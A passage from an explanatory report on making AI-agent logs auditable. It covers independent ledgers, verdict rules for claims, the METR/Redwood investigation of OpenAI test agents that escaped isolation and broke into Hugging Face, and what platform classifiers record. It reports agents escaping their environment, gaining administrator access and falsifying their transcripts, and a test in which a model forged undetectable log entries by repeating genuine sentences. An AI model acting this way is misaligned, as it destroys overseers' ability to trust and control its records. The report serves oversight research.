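The high detection rates are not very surprising, because the script checks for exact text and so flags almost any new sentence that never passed between the harness and the model. False alarms are the harder problem, because harnesses shorten, reformat and annotate what they save. The held-out test doesn't resolve this problem. The researchers added some exceptions after reading the held-out logs, and without those exceptions the script would have flagged about a third of the genuine ones.

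The GPT-5.5 test is the most convincing because nobody could adjust the rules to fit the results. Its count of zero false alarms covers inventions and rewrites. The script also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, all because of real gaps in SWE-agent's logs. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with ledgers from other tasks, and the script flagged every one. Still, zero false alarms in 84 logs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. In later runs of the two remaining harnesses under the same rules, the script found 52 of 56 alterations and flagged none of 56 unaltered logs, though five of the 52 depended on a correction to the scoring after the run.

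Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger, and had it try to add an undetectable false entry to each of 100 logs. The 65 attempts that used new text all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log all succeeded, because the script checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how often. A stricter version allowed each sentence in the ledger to match only once, apart from tool results. It caught every attempt in the second round of 50, but also flagged two of 21 genuine cline logs that the original version had passed.

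A harness can also give the model false information, which the ledger then records as part of the conversation. To test this, the researchers made a harness change failed test results to passes before the model or the log received them. Model traffic alone would not have revealed the change, but the ledger's operating system records showed that the test process had ended with an error. These records exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failed result to change and raised no alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

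### How far the result extends

Dai and colleagues conclude that a record becomes evidence through a second writer, "not a better reader". Their experiments support the claim about a second writer more strongly than the claim about readers. The readers had to spot alterations without the ledger, while the script had both records. When readers received the ledger, the researchers asked them about the fault and its evidence, not about alterations. On the first 140 runs, the rate at which they named the fault changed by two points or less. A reader who used the ledger to look for discrepancies might do much better. Exact comparison by a script is still the sensible choice, because it takes little compute and doesn't depend on judgement.

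The tasks were also small, with runs of at most seven minutes, and the researchers changed only one item in each altered log. An agent that works for hours, hands tasks to other agents and repeatedly shortens its conversation would produce more differences for innocent reasons, and nobody has measured how many false alarms these would cause.

It matters more that all the tasks involved coding. A coding agent mostly changes files and runs programs on one machine, where a sandbox can record the effects. The accounting firm's agent acts through a mail service on someone else's computers. Its sandbox could record that the email tool ran and ended normally, but not whether the message arrived. For that, the firm would need a record from the mail service. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that every service an agent contacts sign a receipt for each interaction, encrypt it so that only the agent's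 owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Outside services could then also act as the second writer, but only if they agree to issue receipts.

Even on a single machine, the ledger misses some operations. It records changes to files but not reads, so it contains the payroll read only because the request and the file's contents passed between the harness and the model. If the harness's own code opened the file and sent nothing about it to the model, neither record would show the read. Recording at the level of the operating system can capture more. *AgentSpy* (2026) runs the agent in a small virtual machine and applies rules to the agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as a request to open a file.

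The ledger also can't confirm the instructions that the harness writes for the model, because no other party observes that step. For the final tool result, it contains only the process's exit code, not the text. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test changed "failed" to "passed" in a final tool result.

Finally, the method assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. The researchers isolated the harness so that it could reach the model only through the logging program, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. This protects the ledger from the harness, but the operator can still rewrite it. A ledger on the accounting firm's own server would therefore be weak evidence if a client accused the firm of hiding the payroll read.

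The model's provider may hold its own copies of the model calls, which the firm can't change. For the three harnesses in the main GPT-5.5 test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each was identical to the ledger's. For the other two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls. The provider's copies could help settle a dispute between the firm and its client about what the harness sent to the model. They are less useful in a dispute with the provider, because neither the harness nor the ledger can record the provider's own operations, such as classifier runs.

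## How can a claim about an agent be checked on request?

A client of the accounting firm is more likely to ask for proof of a claim on the firm's website, such as "a person approves every external email", than for a reconciled log. Even a firm with good records may struggle to answer, because nobody has decided which emails the claim covers, what counts as approval, or whose records would settle a disagreement.

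*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a method for turning a claim about an agent into one that an outsider can check. The method extends Nian and colleagues' idea of policy checkability from single actions to claims about many actions. It also borrows from assurance work, in which an accountant asked to vouch for a statement first finds out whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained.

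### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Under this method, a claim is auditable if the parties have specified four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, each obtainable from a named writer
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be checked against a log because it specifies none of these. A claim needs to name who writes the records because an auditor's trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

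The parties also have to agree on all this before anyone reads the records. If the firm looked at its logs first and found a chat confirmation for every email but a grant for only half, it could define approval as a chat confirmation and pass the check.

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
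- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and every action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither. The auditor then names the missing record.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists the evidence needed for six claims that operators commonly make:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | model, tool descriptions and controls identified in each run's record, matched with the versions in force | whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
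| "Every external action is logged." | the agent's log, matched in both directions with a record that every such action must reach | whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | user-approved grants that cover each action and its arguments | what the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P." | the policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | compliance with rules about meaning |
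| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | an outside checkpoint for integrity and a second record for completeness | events that no second record covers |
| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege." | the version tested, results for each data source next to a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | whether the result holds in a new deployment |

The last claim needs a baseline because a method with a decent score may be little better than flagging every agent. CatchBench, a benchmark described in the same paper, tests methods for spotting agents that have more permissions than their tasks need. A set of five rules scores 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a method that flags every agent scores 0.601. On two of the six data sources, flagging every agent does slightly better than the rules.

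### One claim, five states of evidence

The paper's worked example was made up for teaching, and no agent was run. The press email and the lost grant log described earlier come from this example. In it, a firm has an agent that reads one folder of documents, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The auditable version is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7, described earlier, requires a signed-in person to have approved a grant for the exact recipient and attachment before the email went out. This claim is narrower than the firm's original statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover several documents.

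Three records would settle the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server writes the log of grants, and a mail gateway, through which every external email has to pass, writes the delivery log. The example goes through five states of evidence:

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's configuration, which lets it email any address and has an approval step | Undecidable for the whole claim |
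| B | One email on which all three logs agree about the recipient and the attachment | This email complied |
| C | A delivered email with a chat confirmation but no grant in a complete grant log | This email violated P-7, so the claim is contradicted |
| D | An email whose entry names no grant, sent in an hour for which the grant log is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | A valid signed log with three emails, and a delivery log with four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

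In state A, the configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent. In state B, the server recorded the approval four seconds before the gateway recorded the delivery. That confirms the claim for one email, but confirming the whole claim would require an earlier approval record for every other delivery in March.

State C determines the verdict, which means only that the email lacked the grant P-7 requires. The user may well have wanted the agent to send it, but the records can't show what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

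In state D, the grant is missing from the records but may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor reports the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

In state E, an email with no log entry and no grant may not be a violation, because the claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and a person may have used the same account. Alternatively, the agent may have sent the email outside its logged path, or the log may have lost the entry. The firm could prevent this uncertainty in future by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

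Without state C, the claim would have been undecidable, not supported.

### Why refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

Suppose two sequences of events in March would have left the same records, and the claim is true in only one of them. An auditor who reads only those records has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one case, so an auditor who must never give a wrong verdict can only answer "undecidable".

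In this example, emails a and b have valid grants and email c has none:

| | Emails sent | Agent's log | Gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 (claim true) | a, b | a, b | a, b |
| History 2 (claim false) | a, b, c | a, b | a, b, c |

With only the agent's log, the auditor can't tell the two histories apart. The gateway's log distinguishes them.

A single exception refutes the claim. If the gateway recorded c as the agent's email and a complete grant log has no grant for it, then every history that fits the records contains the violation, even if the records of other emails are lost.

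To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out every history with a hidden violation. Suppose the agent could have sent an unapproved email without changing any record outside its own team's control. Then any records that fit the claim would also fit a history in which the agent sent such an email, so the auditor could never justify a verdict of "supported". Signatures and checkpoints on the agent's log wouldn't reveal the email, just as they didn't reveal the missing payroll read.

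If only the agent's software records approvals, the log could look the same whether or not a person approved anything. An independent record that omits the recipient is also weak evidence, because the person may have approved a different recipient.

For a claim that something happened at least once, the position is reversed. One authenticated case supports it, and refuting it requires complete coverage.

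These proofs are short and follow almost directly from the requirement that the auditor never be wrong. This requirement is stricter than ordinary auditing, in which auditors test samples and disregard errors too small to matter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* deliberately excludes both practices. An operator with 10,000 emails in scope may do better to make a weaker claim, such as "at least 99% of emails had approval". If an auditor picks 300 deliveries at random from the gateway's log and all comply, the true violation rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That would be good evidence for the weaker claim, but it could not establish that every email had approval.

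### Where the assumptions may fail

The proofs use a simplified model in which the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never records one that it didn't take. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can also invent entries. In state C, the gateway establishes the delivery, but the agent's own entry establishes that the agent sent the email. If that entry could be false, the contradiction would be less certain. However, a firm has little reason to invent an entry that counts against it. It has much more reason to invent an approval, so P-7 requires a grant from the server.

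The model also assumes that the audited party does not control the independent writers. In the example, the gateway and the authorization server belong to the same firm, and other teams export their logs. This is adequate for a manager who wants to check the agent's team, but not for a client who suspects the whole firm.

Independent records must also be accurate, and an approval from a signed-in account must come from the account's holder. Someone else might use an unlocked computer, or an agent that controls an employee's browser might press the approval button itself. Finally, the records can support a claim only if no action can bypass the gateway. If the agent can also share a document through a web link, a complete record of emails won't cover everything that left the firm.

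### What to do when someone asks for proof

Suppose the accounting firm's client asks in May for proof that a person approved every email the agent sent her company in March. The method leads to a procedure like this:

1. Write down the four parts of the claim and agree on them with the person asking. The client may want to include emails without attachments, for example.
2. Suspend any automatic deletion of the relevant records, and note which records are already gone.
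3. Have whoever runs each system send its record directly to the person checking. If the agent's team collects all the logs first, it has a chance to alter all of them.
4. Check each record separately. Compare the agent's log with a checkpoint from its outside holder, and look for unexplained gaps in every log.
5. Reconcile the agent's log with the independent record, and look for a grant for each delivery in scope.
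6. Give a verdict on each email, and then apply the agreed rule to the whole claim.
7. Report the verdict, the number of emails behind it, every exception, every missing record and anything that the records could not settle.

The mail server at the client's company logged every email that arrived from the firm, and the firm can't change that log. The client still needs the firm's records to find out which emails came from the agent and whether anyone approved them.

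A regulator or an auditor may set a different scope, but the firm can follow the same steps. It should always hand over only the fields that the decision rule uses, since a full delivery log would reveal its correspondence with other clients.

Suppose the delivery log lists 212 emails to the client. The firm finds a valid grant for 206, but it has lost the grant log for the hour that covers the other six. The firm should report that the claim is undecidable, that 206 of the 212 emails complied, and that the missing hour of the grant log would have settled the rest. Reporting "we found no violations" would be true but misleading, while reporting six violations would treat a lost record as proof. The firm should also report when and how it lost the log.

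Before giving up on the six emails, the firm should look for substitute evidence. The authorization server in the worked example issues each grant as a signed token. If another system kept a copy of a token, the token's signature could show that the server issued the grant, but the firm would still have to show that a person approved it.

The firm could also claim that every email outside the missing hour had approval. That is legitimate if the firm also reports the original claim and says that it narrowed the scope after reading the records. If it could leave out inconvenient hours without saying so, it could make almost any claim look supported.

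*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* leaves open who should bear the consequences of an "undecidable" verdict. If there is no penalty for a missing log, an operator with something to hide is better off losing it. A customer can reduce this incentive with a contract under which unexplained gaps count against the operator.

Nobody has yet tested the method. The paper suggests testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and measuring how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take.

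### A real reconstruction: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote a 37-page report, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a 91-page one together. The investigators had far more data than the firm in the worked example, but they faced the same questions about who wrote each record and what it left out.

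METR's joint report with Redwood, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relied mainly on transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and on a copy of a message board the agents had improvised on an internal server meant for software packages.

| Record | Who held it | What the outside investigators received |
|---|---|---|
| Message board, from 8 July | OpenAI | about 1.2 million entries |
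| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | about 80 at first, and eventually about 1,300 |
| Activity from 26 June to 6 July | OpenAI | one transcript, but no copy of the earlier message board |
| Other data on OpenAI's infrastructure | OpenAI | no direct access, but they could request datasets |
| Records of the intrusion into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | its timeline of events |

OpenAI linked the incident to Hugging Face by comparing records that the two companies had kept separately. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These matches are strong evidence that both companies were investigating the same incident, because neither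 wrote the other's records.

The outside investigators, by contrast, got nearly all their data from OpenAI. Three of them worked at its offices for a total of six days over three visits. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

On the second visit, the investigators tested whether their transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those fifteen in the roughly 285 transcripts they had by then. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided the much larger set.

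In the larger set, a new sample of 100 messages gave a much better result. The investigators traced 93 messages to the exact actions that wrote them and another six to the likely agent but not the action, and could not trace the last one. METR concludes that the transcripts cover the agents behind "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is a little too confident, since one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of the activity itself, because some end early and others lost material when the agents' containers (isolated software environments) reset.

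This was the coverage test that the March claim needs, and it changed what the investigators received. But it could detect a missing agent only if it had posted on this board. Some agents also exchanged information elsewhere, although METR believes this was a small part of the total. Since OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, the comparison offers limited protection against an omission by OpenAI, though METR doesn't allege one.

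### How the investigators reached their numbers

The published figures are about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Each figure depends on how its terms are defined.

The figure of 1,200 closely matches the 1,196 transcripts OpenAI found by searching for the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents began their messages with. Such a search may include agents that only read the board. The figure of 700 is based on labels that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the transcripts. It includes agents that attacked Hugging Face and those that clearly prepared to do so, for example by searching for exposed credentials.

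The investigators started their message count from the 1.2 million entries beginning with "zz". About 87% were file fragments, which they grouped into nearly 6,000 files. They estimated that there were about 63,000 other identifiable messages. A second method, based on what agents wrote and read in their transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages. METR considers that figure too high because it probably includes duplicates and failed attempts to post. "More than 70,000" is therefore a reasonable estimate.

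*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) gives a separate count of 17,600 agent actions, apparently recovered from Hugging Face's records. METR's total counts messages, so this figure neither confirms nor contradicts it.

The transcripts also lacked the time of each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a command that displays the date. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates are good enough for a timeline of the attack, but not for settling whether an approval came four seconds before an email.

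### What stayed unresolved

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The transcript showed a different command from the one the system ran, or an output that the command had not produced. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. These cases contradict the assumption that the audited party never records an action it didn't take.

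This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts could both be true if those graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts that METR received. OpenAI may also be referring to other attempts, since the statement appears in a discussion that includes earlier training runs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the investigation's scope.

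The message board is also open to some doubt, because agents had gained administrator access to its host system by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and it considers a significant alteration unlikely. An outside checkpoint from before 19 July would have let the investigators check the messages it covered.

The analysis is another source of uncertainty. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. They found no sign that it had lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed a lie.

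These limits matter most for claims that something never happened. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* would still treat "no agent tried to alert a human" as undecidable, because some activity is missing from the record and the search may have overlooked a case. By contrast, one authenticated example is enough to support the claim that some agents falsified their transcripts.

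OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. The report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the period in scope as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the origins of the behaviour in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which could take weeks or months.

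OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the joint report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

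A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, required by law if companies don't agree to it. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI for sharing more data when asked, and the larger set of transcripts supports its account of OpenAI's cooperation. But OpenAI was free to refuse, and the investigators would then have had to publish with transcripts covering less than a third of the relevant activity.

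## Which operations does a platform run that the operator cannot see?

METR could ask OpenAI for more transcripts, but an ordinary customer such as the accounting firm gets only what its platform puts into replies, alerts and exports. Some of what happens to a request appears in none of these. Most of the operations in this table are documented by at least one platform, but the last is only a possibility.

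| Operation | Status | Is the operator told? |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier checks a request or reply and lets it pass | Documented | Often not |
| A classifier declines a request or stops a reply | Documented | Yes, usually with a category |
| The platform adds instructions to the prompt | Documented as a capability | No notice described |
| Another model answers | Documented | Yes, in the response |
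| The platform summarises the model's reasoning | Documented | Yes, but not what the summary omits |
| The platform shortens or drops earlier context | Documented | In part |
| The platform runs a tool on its own servers | Documented | Yes, the call and result appear in the reply |
| The platform updates a model or classifier | Documented | Often for models, rarely for classifiers |
| Abuse monitoring analyses the traffic | Documented | Only if it leads to an alert, warning or restriction |
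| A person reviews a conversation | Documented | No notice of each review described |
| A cheaper model answers under the requested model's name | Possible, not documented | No |

### What the platforms document

Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request to its Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, these classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory. The employee at the accounting firm could therefore trigger one without typing anything suspicious, since an invoice from a client that sells penetration tests (authorised break-ins that look for security flaws) might be enough. Anthropic has also developed probes that read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce text. Customers don't receive the activations, so they couldn't repeat such a check.

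A classifier's result can also change the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply when a classifier detects a possible attempt to generate spam or malware. Anthropic lists "prompt modification" among its enforcement measures, alongside warnings and account restrictions. This doesn't show how often Anthropic changes prompts. The 2025 post doesn't mention notifying the customer, who would receive what looked like an ordinary reply.

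Server-side tools are easier to follow, because the reply contains a block for each call and its result. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that the API (the interface through which a customer's software uses the model) returns the stop reason "pause_turn" if a series of such calls reaches its limit. The files a tool worked on may not last as long as the record of the call. OpenAI deletes the data in its hosted containers when a container expires, so an auditor might find a record that a tool created a spreadsheet but be unable to inspect the spreadsheet itself.

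Platforms keep records of their own monitoring. By default, OpenAI stores abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, replies and "classifier outputs". Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose inputs and outputs it has agreed not to store. In describing these records, neither company mentions a way for customers to obtain them. Microsoft also classifies the prompts and replies that pass through its Azure OpenAI service and uses the results to look for patterns of abuse.

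Some checks are visible to the operator only as a delay. OpenAI may hold back a streamed reply, which normally arrives word by word, while it runs further checks on a user who may be violating its policies. Streaming begins if the checks pass. An operator that logs response times would see the pause but couldn't tell it from one caused by a busy server.

People may also read the traffic. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how the company can suspend a single user after human review and warnings, or a whole organisation if the operator has not given each user a separate identifier. The operator learns of the suspension when its requests fail with the error code `cyber_policy`. The document does not mention any notice for a review that ends without a suspension.

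A platform could also save money at busy times by using a compressed version of a model while reporting the usual name. None of these documents contains evidence of this practice. Checking from outside the platform which model answered requires separate methods.

### Anthropic's response fields

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* specifies what an operator receives when a classifier on one of its newer models declines a request. The response has HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so monitoring that counts errors never registers it. In a batch job, the refused item even has the result type "succeeded". To find the refusal, the operator's software has to read these fields:

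| Field | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `stop_reason` | Why the reply ended, with "refusal" for a classifier's decline | Whether a classifier checked a reply that ended normally |
| `stop_details` | The policy category and a readable explanation | Everything, unless the reply ended in a refusal |
| `fallback` block | The model that declined, the one that took over and the category | The classifier's version and the passage that triggered it |
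| `usage.iterations` | Each model's attempt, with token counts | Why an attempt failed, and any classifier run that passed |
| `model` | The model that produced the returned message | Whether another model declined first |

Refusals have five named categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning, and other breaches of the usage policy. If a refusal fits none of them, the category and the explanation are both null, which Anthropic describes as a normal and permanent value. The operator then knows that a classifier declined the request but not why. When there is an explanation, its wording can change, so software can't reliably use it to sort refusals.

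A check that passes appears to leave no field in the reply. If all six classifier runs in the accounting firm's example passed, each of the three replies would contain `stop_details: null` and nothing else about the checks. The replies would look the same if the platform had run no checks.

Fallbacks are better documented. API customers get a fallback only if they request it, whereas Anthropic's own apps switch models by default and notify the user. An API customer can name up to three fallback models or let Anthropic choose one according to the category. Anthropic doesn't publish the default choices for each model, so the operator can learn which model answered only from the response. The `fallback` block gives the exact ID of the model that took over, but for the requested model it repeats the name the operator sent, which may be less exact.

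For about an hour after a fallback, the API can send further requests in the same conversation straight to the second model without trying the first, a practice called sticky routing. No model declines on those turns, so the responses have no `fallback` block and no category. The operator can still recognise them because `usage.iterations` has a "fallback_message" entry and no entry for the requested model. An auditor needs the earlier turn to find the reason for the fallback. Anthropic also warns that the requested model may run again at any time, so one model might answer at 10:00, another at 10:05 and the first again at 11:30, all under the same request settings.

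A classifier can also stop a reply partway through. If the reply is streaming, the operator has already received the partial text, and the second model continues from it. Otherwise, the API omits the partial text and the second model answers without seeing it, but `usage.iterations` still counts the omitted tokens. An auditor might therefore learn that the first model wrote 300 tokens before a classifier stopped it, but have no way to read them.

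The second model may also lack earlier reasoning, because the API drops stored reasoning blocks that the model can't read. Anthropic publishes the rules for this, but none of the fields above lists what was dropped. Operators can't work it out from token counts either, because the two models can count the same request differently. In Anthropic's example, a request counts as 535 input tokens for the model that declined and 412 for the fallback.

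An operator can lose information that the platform reports. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing harness Inspect, states that a refused task typically scores zero by default, which looks the same as a real failure. It also states that the API doesn't report why a model declined if a fallback then answered. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this, listing the refusal category in the `fallback` block. An operator should therefore save the whole response, not only the fields its harness extracts, and do the same for sub-agents. Sub-agents' refusals are separate from the main agent's, and their calls need their own fallback settings.

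### How other platforms report their checks

An OpenAI customer can ask for moderation scores with a reply. OpenAI then returns results for the input and the output, even if it flags neither, and returns an error if a check could not finish. An auditor can therefore tell a check that flagged nothing from one that failed to run. The scores cover the arguments and results of tool calls but not the tools' descriptions. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, so scores for the same content may change over time.

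These scores come from a classifier that the operator requested. A reply in *New feature* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that the scores help developers enforce their own policies and don't stop the model from processing the input. An operator can't learn from them how OpenAI's own safety checks classified the request.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a further system for agents, which reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions, for example before transferring sensitive data. The review runs separately from the agent, so the accounting firm's email might already have gone out when a concern arises. OpenAI can then stop the conversation, and it sends an alert if the operator has set up an address to receive one. Alerts for API projects and company workspaces are separate, so an operator with both has to subscribe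 twice. The monitoring doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface.

According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, an alert identifies the request, the response and the model, and gives the time, one of four types of concern, a short reason and whether OpenAI registered a block. The reason adds little because it is derived from the type of concern, and it is null for customers with zero data retention. A registered block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. OpenAI warns that the alerts "do not provide a complete audit history".

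Microsoft, Amazon and Google return more detail about filters that customers can configure. As of 2025, Azure OpenAI's content filter gave the prompt and the reply a severity level for each category of harm, including "safe". If the filter was unavailable, the request could still go through, with an error in place of the filter's result. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails reported whether they had intervened and, if the customer turned on tracing, which rule had matched. Google's Gemini API returned safety ratings estimating the probability of each kind of harm, and gave a reason when it blocked a prompt.

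| Check | Result when it passes | Result when it flags something | Version of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety classifiers | None | Category, which may be null | None |
| OpenAI's moderation scores | Scores, on request | Flag and scores, without blocking | General model name |
| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | None | Alert with a type of concern | None |
| Azure OpenAI's content filter | Severity for each category | Category and severity | None |
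| Bedrock Guardrails | Assessment, with tracing on | Matching rule, with tracing on | Version of the customer's settings |
| Gemini's safety ratings | Probability for each category | Ratings or a block reason | None |

The more detailed reports cover only the filters that customers can configure. An Azure customer who receives "safe" for every category can't tell from that result whether Microsoft's separate abuse monitoring has found a pattern in its traffic. Bedrock's version number shows whether the customer's own rules changed, but not whether Amazon updated the classifier that applies them.

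### What the audit exports contain

Enterprise customers can also obtain audit logs. OpenAI describes the audit log for its API platform as an immutable record of administrative activity. Such a log helps identify who created an access key, but it doesn't show what an agent did with that key.

OpenAI's compliance platform exports conversations as well. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a new system for these logs and announced that it would remove the old one on 5 June. A customer that missed the change could have a gap in its records from that date, regardless of what its agents did. OpenAI keeps its internal audit and security logs separately. Anthropic recommends that customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock turn on private storage for prompts and replies. This gives them a copy they control, but it too lacks the classifier runs.

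An export can also omit an operation it should cover. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's documents and email, normally lists the files it reads in the customer's audit log. In August 2025, the security researcher Zack Korman reported that Copilot could summarise a file without listing it there. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but, according to Korman, did not plan to notify customers.

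The fix couldn't restore entries that Copilot had never written. Suppose a company later searched its logs from that spring to find out who had used Copilot to read a confidential contract. It would get a list of names, with no sign that some might be missing. It would have no reason to check another source, such as employees' saved conversations, unless it had heard about the fault from somebody other than Microsoft.

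### Three explanations for the same decline

If a platform reports only the requests it declines, an auditor can't test the claim that it screened every request, just as an auditor couldn't test the claim about approved emails from the agent's log alone. The missing records can also keep an operator from explaining a change in its own results.

Suppose that the accounting firm uses an agent to read 10,000 invoices a month, with one request per invoice. In May it gets 9,000 right (90%), and in June 8,700 (87%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference of three percentage points is more than six times its standard error of about 0.45 points. For each request, the firm's log contains the time, the name of the requested model, a fingerprint of the invoice and whether the answer was correct. All three of these invented explanations fit:

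| Cause | What changed in June | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | A new version gets 87% of invoices right | 10,000 × 0.87 = 8,700 |
| Different inputs | The model still gets 92% of typed and 72% of scanned invoices right, but scans rise from 10% to 25% of the total | 7,500 × 0.92 + 2,500 × 0.72 = 8,700 |
| Classifier action | A classifier sends 1,000 requests to a weaker model, which gets 60% right | 9,000 × 0.90 + 1,000 × 0.60 = 8,700 |

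The firm's response should depend on the cause. It could return to the old model version, ask clients for better documents, or ask the platform to correct the classifier. With this log, it would be guessing. Three more fields would separate the explanations:

| Field | Model update | Different inputs | Classifier action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version that answered | Changes for every request after the update | No change | Differs for 1,000 requests |
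| Type of invoice | Same mix as in May | More scans | Same mix as in May |
| Classifier result and action | No new actions | No new actions | 1,000 new switches |

The firm can record the invoice type itself, but it relies on the platform for the other two. On Anthropic's API, the firm could log which model answered and any fallback, which would be enough for this version of the example. If the classifier had instead added instructions to 1,000 prompts, the model field would be the same in May and June, and the firm could find the cause only from a log entry for the classifier's action.

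If the firm resent 1,000 typical invoices from May and the agent got about 87% right, different inputs could not be the main cause, but a new model or a stricter classifier could be. Anthropic continues to adjust its classifiers and is working on factoring in how much it trusts an account. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* says the company may also temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies. The same invoice could therefore pass in May and trigger a classifier in June even if the model had not changed.

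Causes can also combine. For example, scanned invoices might contain garbled text that triggers the classifier more often. Monthly totals would show more scans and more classifier actions, but not whether they involved the same requests. The firm therefore needs all three fields in each request's entry.

Refusals can change measured success by much more than three points. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. An operator whose log contains only "correct" and "incorrect" could mistake the lower score for a lack of ability.

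### A minimum entry for a classifier run

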